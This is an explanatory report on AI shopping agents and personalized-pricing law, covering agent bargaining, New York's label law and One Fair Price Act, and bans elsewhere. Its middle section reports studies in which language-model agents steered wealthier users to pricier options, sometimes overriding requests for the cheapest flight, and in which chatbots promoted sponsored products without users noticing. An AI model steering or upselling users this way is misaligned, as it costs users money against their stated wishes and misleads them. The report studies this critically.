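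The leak that Alavi and Nozari found could save some of these deals. If the seller's agent learned from the conversation that the buyer's agent valued the good at $100, its 20% rule would lower the offer to $80. A seller that had promised nothing could also use the leak to raise its price to $80 if it had planned to charge less, but the buyer's demand for 20% would still stop it from charging $100. A firm demand protects the buyer even when its valuation leaks, as long as the seller believes the agent will keep to it. If the owner often steps in to buy after the agent refuses, the seller may learn to hold out for $96.

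### What verification can and cannot repair

A seller could prove that its agent followed the 20% rule, for instance by using secure hardware to certify which program calculated the price. In the example, the deal would still fail even with proof that the seller's agent calculated $96 as 80% of $120, because the buyer's agent would still value the good at $100 and pay no more than $80.

Evidence about the headphones themselves could help. Suppose the seller can prove that they suit the buyer's phone particularly well. If this raised the buyer's estimate to $120, the cap would rise to $96 and the two agents would trade. If it raised the estimate only to $110, the cap would be $88 and the deal would still fail.

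| Why the deal fails | Can proof repair it? |
|---|---|
| The buyer doubts that the seller followed its rule | Yes, if the proof covers how the agent set the price |
| The agents disagree about what the good is worth | Sometimes, if the evidence changes the buyer's estimate enough |
| They agree on the value, but the buyer demands more than the seller promises | No, one of them must change its rule |

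A proof also can't establish what the good is worth to a person, or that 20% is a fair share. It can show which declared data the software used, but not whether those data are correct. Xie makes a similar point about Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which keeps signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy. These records can show that the purchase was authorized, but not that the price was fair.

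The buyer's agent could also prove its cap to the seller, which would prevent offers that are certain to fail. But a seller that knew both the $80 cap and the 20% demand could divide 80 by 0.8 and learn that the buyer's agent values the good at $100.

Proof can still change which rules people choose. In one of Xie's numerical examples, buyers who can't check a seller's conduct demand 25% of the value, and the seller charges as much as it can. When the seller can prove that it is keeping prices down, it does so, and buyers demand only 5%. Both sides are better off, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this outcome is possible, and no field evidence yet shows that it is common. Sellers may also invest too much in proof when its main effect is to persuade buyers to accept higher prices.

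### Giving the agent fairness rules

An agent can refuse a low offer without resenting it. If the seller has no costs, an agent that demands 20% of the value refuses the same offers as a person in Fehr and Schmidt's model with *a* = 1/3, who moderately dislikes getting less than the seller. Unlike a person, the agent won't give in just because the shop is about to close. Niszczota and Antoniou's results suggest that people would not mind an agent refusing low offers for them.

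Xie recommends combining several rules. In the headphone example, the owner could tell the agent to buy automatically at $80 or less when it is confident in its estimate, and never to spend more than $100. Between those prices, the agent would ask for evidence that might change its decision, and consult the owner only if the possible gain was worth the delay. It would then ask a question about the $96 offer instead of refusing it.

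Demanding a higher share protects the owner from overpaying but makes the agent turn down more good deals, especially when its estimates are unreliable. If the agent refuses to pay $96 for headphones it estimates are worth $100 to the owner, the refusal costs the owner $4 when the estimate is right, but $24 when the headphones are really worth $120.

Many people judge fairness by what others pay, and a minimum share doesn't address this. An agent with a 20% minimum would pay $80 for something its user values at $100, even if the seller charges everyone else $50. Xie suggests owners could instead limit the markup over a benchmark price. The agent would need a reliable benchmark, such as a public list price or the prices other users' agents have recently received. A company with millions of users could collect those prices far more easily than the volunteers who compared their Instacart screenshots.

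An agent can also remember sellers that quoted excessive prices and avoid them later. In Xie's model, this restrains a seller only if the agent can recognize the seller next time, so it is much less effective against sellers that can easily open a new account under another name.

The company that supplies the agent may not want it to refuse offers often. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. If a user tells Muse to reject unfair prices, Meta could lose a fee each time Muse refuses an offer. Users would therefore need a record of the offers Muse accepted and refused to check whether it followed their rules.

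## Personal agents that steer wealthier users to dearer options

A shopping agent can cost its user money even if it reveals nothing to a seller, because it chooses which options the user sees. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose more expensive options for people who appear rich. In about 325,000 trials, they gave 13 language models personal data about invented users and asked the models to recommend a flight, a health insurance plan or a graduate program. The options and prices were the same for every user. No seller took part, and nobody told the models to make money or to consider what a user could afford. Eight of the 13 models still recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of decision for which they gave enough valid answers.

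### Thirty-two users named Alex

Each invented user had five traits with two levels each: finances (rich or troubled), job (senior or hourly), health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The researchers used every combination once, which gave 2⁵ = 32 users, half of them wealthy. They named every user Alex so that names could not affect the results.

The agents searched fixed lists of 200 options. The flights were from Denver to Chicago and cost $91 to $883. The insurance plans cost $85 to $1,350 a month. The graduate programs were PhDs in computer science. For each request, the agent recommended five options, and the researchers recorded the average price of the five.

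All 32 users made the same requests. For flights, they asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable or one under $200. The researchers paired each of these four with each of five remarks that gave no hint of wealth, such as "I'm planning ahead for next year", to make 20 requests per user.

Some agents had no information about the user, and some had the whole profile in their instructions. Others could call a tool that returned one trait at a time, or open emails in an inbox of ten, two about each trait. Rich and poor users had emails with the same subject lines but different contents. For example, a tax email listed capital gains of $847,000 for a rich user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. In some versions, the researchers blocked one trait or limited how many emails the agent could open.

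### The same request, a dearer list

The table shows how much more the recommendations cost for wealthy users than for poor ones when the agent could look up all five traits. Each figure is an average over all 20 requests.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Graduate programs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid answers |
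| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Larger models were not safer. Among the Claude models, the gap on flights grew from $141 for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, to $198 for Opus 4.8.

Priyanshu and colleagues also compared each group's recommendations with those that agents made when they knew nothing about the user. On average across models, flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than this baseline, and flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. Insurance plans cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

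The researchers conclude that agents mostly upsell the rich. When users stated no preference about price, wealthy users' recommendations moved up the price ranking by 36 percentile points, while poorer users' barely moved. But an agent that knows nothing about its user may already recommend fairly cheap options, which leaves little room to go lower for the poor. Ranking the options by price only partly addressed this, because an option at the 20th percentile can't fall by more than 20 points.

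With graduate programs, steering may hurt poorer users rather than wealthier ones. Agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programs to wealthy users and fully funded ones to poorer users, so a poor applicant might never hear of a top university where they could have won funding. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found a similar pattern. For users described as lower class, one model, Mistral, recommended universities with reputation scores 41% lower, although many universities offer scholarships.

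### When a dearer option suits the user

A richer person may well want a direct flight and a better seat. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, use a simple formula that shows why:

benefit to the user = value of the product − price / user's wealth.

Suppose business class costs $400 more than economy, and the extra comfort adds 0.01 to the value of the flight. The extra cost subtracts 0.002 for someone with $200,000 and 0.1 for someone with $4,000, so the upgrade is worth it only for the wealthier person. An agent that served both perfectly would produce a gap of $400 and harm neither. Opus's gap of $198 therefore doesn't prove harm, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge.

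Other studies have found that agents tailor their advice in this way. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models gave price the most weight when choosing for a family on a budget. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models sent the highest-income users to venues that cost $13.30 more per purchase than those they recommended to the lowest-income users. According to the study, some of this difference may serve users well, but some may reflect assumptions about what rich people like.

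Wu and colleagues' main experiment largely rules out the innocent explanation, because each model had to choose between two flights that were similar except in price. The model worked for a booking company that had suggested it favour certain sponsored airlines, whose flights cost almost twice as much. Each user's request contained clues to their social status, such as their job. On average, the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight to high-status users 64.1% of the time and to low-status users 48.6% of the time.

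If the flights are equally good, the more expensive one is worse for everybody, although the formula implies that a rich person loses less by taking it. The models' recommendations may reflect a trade-off between that smaller loss and the company's request. Reasoning before answering raised the rate at which they recommended the more expensive flight to high-status users by 17.5 percentage points, but did not raise it for low-status users. The experiment shows which users models upsell when an operator encourages it. Priyanshu's agents were not encouraged to upsell, but their options differed in quality as well as price.

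### Asking for the cheapest flight

Tailoring recommendations to a user's wealth is much harder to justify once the user has asked for the cheapest flight. When users did so, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users, though the cheapest flight on the list was $91. In one trial, a user asked for the most affordable fare. The agent found three emails about the user's finances and recommended a $601 business-class ticket.

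Each figure is an average of five recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the cheapest flight was among them. One flight at $91 and four at about $397, for example, would average $336. However, Priyanshu and colleagues report that the agents usually offered the more expensive flight without mentioning that a cheaper one existed.

The evidence against the other models is weaker. For the same request, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) calls this a slight improvement, but these gaps are 80–90% smaller than the two models' overall gaps. In another part of the study, where the agents had no information about users' finances, chance alone produced flight gaps of up to $17. The evidence that agents override a clear request therefore comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest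 of the three Gemini models tested.

Opus's overall gap of $198 understates the gap when users say less about price, because the average includes the small gap for the cheapest flight. If the gap under the price cap was also close to zero, the gaps for the other two requests, any flight and the most comfortable flight, must have averaged more than $350.

A price cap narrowed the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because flights priced between $91 and $200 can't differ by more than $109. The researchers also suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option suitable for a wealthy user, whereas a number leaves less room for interpretation.

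But users have to know the market to choose a good cap. A $199 flight meets a $200 cap but costs more than twice as much as the cheapest flight. Ordinary software could avoid the problem by sorting the flights by price, which requires no judgement about the user.

### Hiding one trait at a time

A natural response is to let users hide sensitive data from their agents. The table shows how the gap between wealthy and poor users changed with the data the agent could access.

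| What the agent could see | Claude Opus 4.8, flights | Gemini 2.5 Flash, flights | GPT-5.5, insurance per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five traits | $198 | $177 | $122 |
| All except finances | $4 | $17 | −$14 |
| All except employment | $224 | $197 | $171 |
| Email subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | $1 |
| Up to two emails | $248 | $175 | $176 |
| Up to ten emails | $59 | $91 | $58 |

Hiding finances largely removed the gap, but the study's design guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show that privacy controls would work. The researchers combined the traits in every possible way, which meant half of the wealthy users had hourly jobs and half of the poor ones had senior jobs. Once an agent could not see finances, every wealthy user looked identical to a poor user with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood. Only chance could produce a gap, however the agent used those remaining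 traits.

In real life, a person's wealth, job and address tend to go together. An agent that can't see an executive's bank balance can still use the job title or address as a proxy for wealth. Priyanshu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for it, because many of the models they tested changed their recommendations in response to clues such as a user's job. Researchers could test proxies directly by giving invented users realistic combinations of traits and hiding only their finances.

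Hiding employment widened the gap for both flights and insurance in 12 of the 13 models, although many of the increases were small. For GPT-5.5, the insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The researchers suspect that employment had been moderating the effect of the financial information.

Hiding a trait could widen the gap between rich and poor users by giving the remaining traits more weight. Suppose an agent judges how rich a user is by the share of visible traits that suggest money. If finances are one trait in five, changing them from poor to rich moves the agent's estimate by a fifth of its full range. If employment is then hidden, finances are one trait in four and the same change moves the estimate by a quarter, so the gap grows by 25%. The agent no longer sees the hourly job that made some wealthy users look less rich. Real models don't weigh all traits equally, though,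 and hiding health information slightly reduced Opus's gap on flights.

This may also be why reading two emails often had a larger effect than reading ten. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two, it chose both of the financial ones in 97% of trials, so it read nothing that contradicted them. When it could open all ten, it might also read that a user with $847,000 in capital gains was trying to avoid eviction. A real inbox would rarely be so contradictory, so more access might widen the gap for real users.

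HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, notes in a brief that hiding data also makes an agent less effective. Someone may want an agent to read financial emails to help with a tax return, but not to use them when choosing a flight. Hiding the emails would prevent both uses, so Priyanshu and colleagues argue that agents also need limits on what they infer from data and how they use it.

### Why an agent with nothing to gain would steer

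Priyanshu's agents gained nothing from a more expensive flight, unlike the vending-machine agents in Andon Labs' tests, whose score depended on taking people's money. But when an agent ignores a request for the cheapest flight, the user still loses money without agreeing to it. This is misaligned extraction, even though the money would go to an airline that did nothing to cause it.

Models may steer wealthier users to more expensive options because they learn from text in which rich people often fly business class. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, which different companies trained, steered largely the same users to more expensive options, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. Shared associations in human writing could explain this similarity, but so could similar training in how to be helpful, if people who rate a model's answers prefer those that seem personal.

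Training models to use tools may add to the effect. The agents were free to ignore the user's profile, but 11 of the 13 models looked up finances in at least 93% of trials, even though many of the requests gave them no reason to. A model can read financial data without letting it affect the recommendation much. GPT-5-nano looked up finances in 87% of trials, yet its gap on flights was only $13. The study doesn't explain why the gap was so small.

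Researchers could narrow down the causes by telling the agents not to consider wealth. If the gap disappeared, it would have come only from the models' assumption that users wanted this kind of personalization. Priyanshu and colleagues did not test such an instruction. Wu and colleagues tested a different one, telling models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case.

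### Invented users and real ones

The invented users were either very rich or struggling, so most real people would probably see smaller differences. Each invented user also made only one request and never replied to the agent, whereas a real user could reject a $601 ticket and ask for something cheaper. Nobody asked real travellers which flights they preferred, so the study can't show how often they would have liked a more expensive recommendation. According to The News International, OpenAI said the version of ChatGPT in the study differs from its consumer shopping product.

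Experiments with shoppers suggest that AI advice can raise spending even when it is not based on the shopper's wealth. Zac and Gal, writing for ProMarket, describe an experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the rest. Those who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, but did not buy better-rated products. The chatbots tended to recommend well-known brands, while Amazon's search favoured best sellers. Spending rose most, by more than €1, among people who used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to promote more expensive products.

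### Whether users could notice and object

Zac and Gal's participants did not detect the steering, even though they trusted the chatbots less than other participants trusted search. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book, and the researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to promote these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top. Only 22.3% of those who used this chatbot said they had noticed any bias.

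When people were warned in advance and the sponsored books were labelled, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance. Noticing the steering may not be enough to prevent its influence either. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant also influenced people who had noticed what it was doing, though less than those who had not.

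Some people objected once they learned how the experiment worked. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, then explained the experiment and let them choose again. The share who kept the book then fell by about five percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used search. The researchers interpret this as reactance (resistance to perceived pressure), but most people who had first kept their book chose to keep it again.

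Wealth-based steering would be harder to notice than a sales pitch, because the agent only has to leave cheaper options off the list. Comparing prices with a neighbour, as the Instacart volunteers did, would not reveal it, since both would pay the same for the same flight. The neighbours would have to compare their whole lists, and even then the agent might have had a good reason for the difference. Laws on personalized pricing may not apply, because each flight's price is the same for both neighbours.

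Users can check for this steering themselves by repeating the request in a session without access to personal data. If the second list of recommendations is cheaper, they can decide whether the extra quality of the first is worth the money. Companies could run this check automatically and tell users when their profile has raised the average price of what the agent recommends. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a related display of what a chatbot has inferred about its user, including socioeconomic status.

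Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' test on 12 models and added short requests that a user without technical skills could make. The most effective request, asking for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This may work less well when the agent finds the options itself, because it could leave flights out of the table.

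A wealthy user who accepts a more expensive flight without knowing about the cheaper one has no reason to complain, and the agent will record a successful booking. A company that trained its agent on completed purchases could therefore reinforce the steering by accident. If the company also took a percentage of each sale, it would have little reason to look for the problem.

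## New York's label law and the state and city bans passed in 2026

People can object to a personalized price only if they know it is personalized. New York's May 2025 law addresses this by requiring sellers to label such prices. In June 2026, the state's legislature voted to replace the label with a ban. Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey, Seattle and New York City also approved bans that year.

### One sentence beside the price

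Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a seller that uses an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set a price must print "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to the price. Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The label doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than usual, which data the seller used, or what anyone else would pay.

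The label law exempts insurers, many financial companies, and prices that undercut a customer's existing subscription rate. Ride-hailing companies can use a passenger's location without a label if they use it only to work out distance and time. The law protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use, so it would not have covered the employers in ZipRecruiter's experiment. The attorney general must first send a suspected violator a letter and allow time to fix the problem. If the seller carries on, a court can impose a fine of up to $1,000 per violation.

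### The retailers' free-speech case

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on July 2, 2025, arguing that forcing sellers to print the label violates their First Amendment right to free speech. The state held off enforcement while the court considered the case, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on October 8, and the label requirement took effect on November 10.

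The outcome depended on how strictly the court examined the law. A state that restricts commercial speech must usually show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, a test called intermediate scrutiny. Courts are more lenient when a law only requires a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, such a law need only be reasonably connected to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

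The retailers said the label did not deserve lenient treatment because it misleads people. In its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), the National Retail Federation argues on appeal that shoppers will imagine a store used their income or health records to raise the price, when it may have given them a discount because they left shoes in an online cart.

Rakoff replied that sellers have to print the sentence only when it is true, and that the retailers were speculating about how shoppers would react. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reprints much of this reasoning. Rakoff also rejected the claim that the label makes sellers take sides in a public controversy. An appeals court had earlier upheld a rule requiring calorie counts on some restaurant menus, although the restaurants did not want to emphasize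 calories. Sellers can add their own message to the label, such as a note that the price is a discount.

The retailers cite research that found benefits from algorithmic pricing, but two of their main examples, studies of airlines and restaurant delivery, are about dynamic pricing. A seller can use dynamic pricing without personal data, and in that case doesn't need the label.

On appeal, the retailers argue that Rakoff should have let them gather evidence before ruling. How shoppers understand the label is a factual question, which researchers could test by showing people the same price with and without the label and asking whether they think they are paying more than others. But in their statements to the court, retailers expressed only fears that customers might be put off. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the appeal as pending.

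In August 2026, the same appeals court struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The judges objected that the law made the apps reveal information about their customers, not just about their own services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026). That distinction favours the label, because a price is part of the seller's own offer.

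### From a label to a ban

The legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on June 4, 2026. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would remove the label requirement and ban surveillance pricing. It defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm that relies even partly on personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. It would also bar sellers from advertising such prices or collecting personal data to set them.

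Insurance pricing, credit-based pricing, and any price that federal or state law expressly authorizes would remain legal. Ride-hailing companies could still assess local supply and demand using locations that riders knowingly share, so they could charge everyone more in a busy area. A surcharge for people with low batteries would probably be illegal, since a battery reading comes from a particular device.

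A court could fine a seller up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and order it to repay customers. Only the attorney general could sue. An earlier version also let individuals sue, but legislators removed that provision during negotiations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Wilson Sonsini and *One Price Fits All*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also describe a new label for prices that change more than once a day, and fines that can rise to match a seller's profits. The bill that passed contains neither provision.

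Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to act on the bill. She had not signed it by November 13, Smalley reported, and supporters worried that she would weaken it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it in their next session, which starts in January 2027, so the final rules could differ from the ones that passed.

### What other places have banned

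Without waiting for Hochul, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on November 12 for a ban that covers both online and in-store prices. The city could fine a business up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). Small businesses could avoid the fine by correcting the problem right away (WNYC, *NYC is one step closer to banning surveillance pricing*). Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban, and a privacy group urged him to sign it (EPIC, 2026, *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*). Seattle's ban became law in October.

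The table compares New York's two bans with those of three other states, using details from Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

| Law | Who must comply | What they may not do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State (not yet signed in mid-November) | Nearly all sellers | Use personal data to charge customers different prices | 180 days after it becomes law |
| New York City | Businesses online and in stores | Use personal data to charge customers different prices | Council vote on November 12, 2026 |
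| Maryland | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services | Use a specific consumer's data to charge that person more for untaxed food | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | Set a customized price for a person or group | July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Sellers of groceries, including household and pet supplies | Use personal data to vary prices between people or groups | August 1, 2027 |

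Maryland's law is the narrowest. It covers only price increases, gives sellers 45 days to fix a violation and does not let customers sue. Legislators also removed wording that would have covered higher prices for a "group of consumers", whereas Connecticut's and New Jersey's laws both mention groups. Software that sorted shoppers into 50 groups and charged each a different price might therefore be legal in Maryland.

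Connecticut combines a ban with a label. Businesses not covered by the ban that use personal data to set prices online must generally display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or something similar, unless the price is discounted or a genuine market price. This wording avoids the retailers' complaint that New York's label makes a discount look like a surcharge.

New Jersey will also stop stores from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027, while a state agency studies their effects. Stores can keep the labels they already have. A shelf label shows every shopper the same price at any given moment, so it is better suited to dynamic pricing than to charging each person differently.

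Since January 2026, California's antitrust law has covered shared pricing tools that use competitors' data. A separate bill against personalized pricing by retailers, AB 2564, would have allowed fines of up to $12,500 per violation, and three times that for intentional ones. It passed the state Assembly in May but had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Smalley named only New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as states with bans.

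### Taking off $5 or adding it

Most of these laws are more lenient on discounts than on surcharges, but a seller can often restructure a surcharge as a discount. Suppose 100 people buy the same item, and a shop's software uses personal data to pick 40 of them for a lower price. The shop could list the item at $7 and add $5 for the other 60, or list it at $12 and take $5 off for the 40. Either way, 40 people pay $7, 60 pay $12 and the shop takes in $1,000. Rakoff noted that giving promotions to some customers and not others is price discrimination by definition.

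| Law | List $12 and take off $5 | List $7 and add $5 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's current label | The 40 people who pay $7 see the label | The 60 people who pay $12 see the label |
| One Fair Price Act | Legal only for certain kinds of discount, with published conditions | Illegal |
| New York City | Legal if the discount is genuine and transparent | Illegal |
| Maryland, for covered food | Usually legal as a promotion or loyalty price | Illegal if the shop raises the price for a specific person |
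| Connecticut, for retailers | Legal if it fits one of the listed exceptions | Illegal unless an exception such as cost applies |
| New Jersey, for groceries | Legal if the shop publishes the conditions and applies them to everyone | Illegal |

Under New York's current law, a shop with a $12 list price may have to show the warning label only to customers who got a lower price. A stricter reading would require the label on all 100 prices, because the software checked every customer's data before setting the price. But then customers couldn't tell from the label whether they got the lower price.

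Both sides in New York say they oppose using personal data to charge people more, but they disagree about which price "more" should be measured from. The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, proposed in *S.8623 May / A.9349 Torres* to ban only increases above a "baseline price", the current price generally available before discounts. But the seller chooses that price. If a shop used to charge all 100 customers $9, it could raise the baseline to $12 and give 40 of them $5 off. The other 60 would pay $3 more than before, though nobody would pay more than the baseline. ZipRecruiter could likewise have listed its service at $499, the highest price its managers allowed, and called every lower price a discount.

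A high list price is risky for the seller because it may drive away new customers, about whom the software knows nothing. The One Fair Price Act also requires the list price to be one that the shop has openly offered to the public for a substantial recent period. A shop therefore could not invent a $12 price for a day, but it would not have to show that many people had paid its list price.

### Which discounts would survive

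The One Fair Price Act mainly limits how a seller chooses who gets a discount. In May, The Business Council's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) listed offers that the group thought an earlier version of the bill would outlaw. Legislators then amended it, and most of those offers now seem to be legal.

| Offer | Under the version that passed |
|---|---|
| Birthday discount | Legal if customers gave their date of birth themselves |
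| Automatic discount for seniors | Legal if they gave their age themselves and the shop notifies them |
| Offer based on past purchases from the shop | Legal if the shop says so and uses no other personal data except loyalty membership |
| Offer to win back a former customer | Legal |
| Discount on an item left in an online cart | Apparently illegal, because the customer has not bought the item |
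| Delivery-app discount based on a customer's searches | Apparently illegal, although the app could offer a discount to a restaurant's new customers |

In each case, the seller would have to disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them. Andrea Stewart-Cousins, the Senate's majority leader, said legislators were not trying to cover loyalty programs and legitimate discounts (BTPM, 2026), and the final text is largely consistent with that.

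The Business Council also cites a poll of 1,025 New Yorkers in which 70% opposed banning loyalty programs and coupons, even if they rely on algorithms. Since the bill would allow both, the poll doesn't show what people think of the practices the bill would ban.

Some real discounts would still disappear. Uber Eats lets restaurants offer discounts based on a customer's searches and previous orders. Uber told Kim that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers, which would help national chains. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the ban would not affect discounts. But if the city's exceptions resemble the state's, they would not cover a discount based on searches.

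The exception for past purchases may be the most important one for learning agents. A customer who buys the same coffee every week at $12 has shown they will pay that much, but one who has stopped buying it may not. An agent could learn from purchase records alone to offer the $7 price only to the second customer. This would be legal if the shop published a rule such as "$5 off if you haven't bought coffee in two months". As in the catalogue experiment, the most loyal customers would not get the best price.

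It is less clear whether a shop could announce that a model uses purchase history to choose who gets a discount. The discount must go to everyone who meets the published conditions, and customers can't check a condition that exists only inside a model. The attorney general could settle this by writing regulations, which the bill permits but does not require. Until then, businesses have some reason to complain about compliance costs. The Business Council said the 2025 law had already confused companies about which prices needed a label, and that companies feared building expensive systems based on a wrong guess. It asked for a year to prepare, and for official guidance at least six months before the ban took effect.

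### Random tests and shopping agents

Instacart's price tests would probably have been legal under all the state laws if the company assigned shoppers at random, as it said, because those laws restrict the use of personal data and random assignment uses none. But software must recognize a shopper's account or device to keep that person in the same test group between visits. New York's definition of personal data covers both, so a strict court might decide that such a test breaks the rules even though the account number doesn't predict what the person would pay.

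The One Fair Price Act would ban sellers from collecting personal data during a price test in order to personalize prices later.

The laws mostly do not cover shopping agents that steer wealthier users to more expensive options. New York's bill, for example, covers only different prices for the same good or service.

The bill could, however, prohibit some bargaining between agents. Suppose a buyer's agent says that its user can spend no more than $80 on headphones, and the shop's agent lowers its offer from $96 to $80. An algorithm has used information about one customer to change that customer's price. Haggling is not on the bill's list of permitted discounts, so the price cut might be illegal unless the shop would give it to anyone who asked. A human salesperson who made the same cut without software would not break the law.

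### Prices that nobody can explain

Legislators anticipated software that writes its own rules. The 2025 law defines an algorithm as an automated process that uses a set of rules, which left some doubt about whether the definition covered systems that learn from data. The One Fair Price Act adds rules "generated by a natural person or by a computational process", which would include a neural network. The ban applies whether or not anyone intended to personalize prices. If an agent told only to raise revenue started charging more to people who had searched for funeral flowers, the shop would be responsible. The company that supplied the software would be liable only if it recklessly disregarded what the shop was doing.

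Investigators would have to show that personal data changed a price, but they would not have to explain how the model reached it. With access to the software, they could repeat a customer's request with the personal data removed. If the price fell from $12 to $7 and nothing else had changed, the personal data caused the difference. The audits of Instacart and Uber showed that this would be much harder without access to the software.

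Inputs that are only loosely personal are a bigger problem. A pricing agent might receive the time of day, the phone model and the neighbourhood, and learn that late-night orders from new phones in one neighbourhood rarely fall when prices rise. The bill covers data that someone could "indirectly" link to a person or device, but a court would have to decide whether a phone model qualifies. The exception for local supply and demand is also a problem, because demand in a neighbourhood partly reflects how much money its residents have.

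### The ban's own free-speech problem

A ban may be harder to defend in court than a label. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law on rent-setting software (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). That part barred landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that helps coordinate them. Caproni held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, and that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, but she said the decision was close.

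Devlin, a lawyer, thinks the same reasoning could threaten the One Fair Price Act, because many shops also act on prices that software recommends. If it applied, the state would have to show a reasonable fit between the ban and its goals. The Act's exceptions could help the state by showing that legislators left most ordinary discounts alone. But a judge might ask why the state must ban discounts on abandoned carts to stop price increases, especially if a label would restrict speech less. Caproni's ruling is preliminary and concerns a law against coordination between landlords, so other judges may not extend it to personalized prices.

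Supporters of the ban can also draw a useful argument from the retailers' suit against the label. Rakoff relied on the retailers' admission that they use personal data to give customers different promotions, and that admission made it hard for them to call the practice hypothetical.

### Enforcement and early effects

Most of the new rules are too recent to have had measurable effects. Maryland's ban took effect on October 1, 2026, but because of its 45-day correction period, the state could not have brought a case before mid-November. Connecticut's and New Jersey's bans start in the summer of 2027. Older consumer laws already cover some of the same conduct. Smalley notes that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by several California district attorneys over app prices that differed inside and outside its stores.

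Whether fines deter sellers will depend heavily on how often investigators catch them. If a shop adds $5 to a sale and risks a $1,000 fine from New York City, the surcharge is profitable if the city fines fewer than one in 200 of these sales. At the state bill's $20,000 for repeat violations, the threshold is one in 4,000. These calculations leave out refunds and bad publicity. A pricing agent won't respond to fines unless someone includes them in its reward, so a careful company would keep personal data out of the agent's inputs.

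New York's label has been in force longer, and researchers could estimate its effect by comparing the same retailer's online sales in New York and a neighbouring state before and after November 10, 2025. They would need to know which prices carried the label and whether the retailer had stopped personalizing prices to avoid it. The comparison would also miss any effect that spread to the neighbouring state. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Smalley that companies forced to change their pricing for New York City may change it for the whole country.

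## Disclosure and equal-treatment rules: the FTC, the European Union and China

New York's label law requires sellers to tell shoppers that an algorithm used their data to set a price, but not why it set that price. The FTC wants sellers throughout the United States to disclose both, though it has no power to ban personalized pricing. The European Union already requires a short notice, and China forbids price differences that its regulators or courts consider unreasonable.

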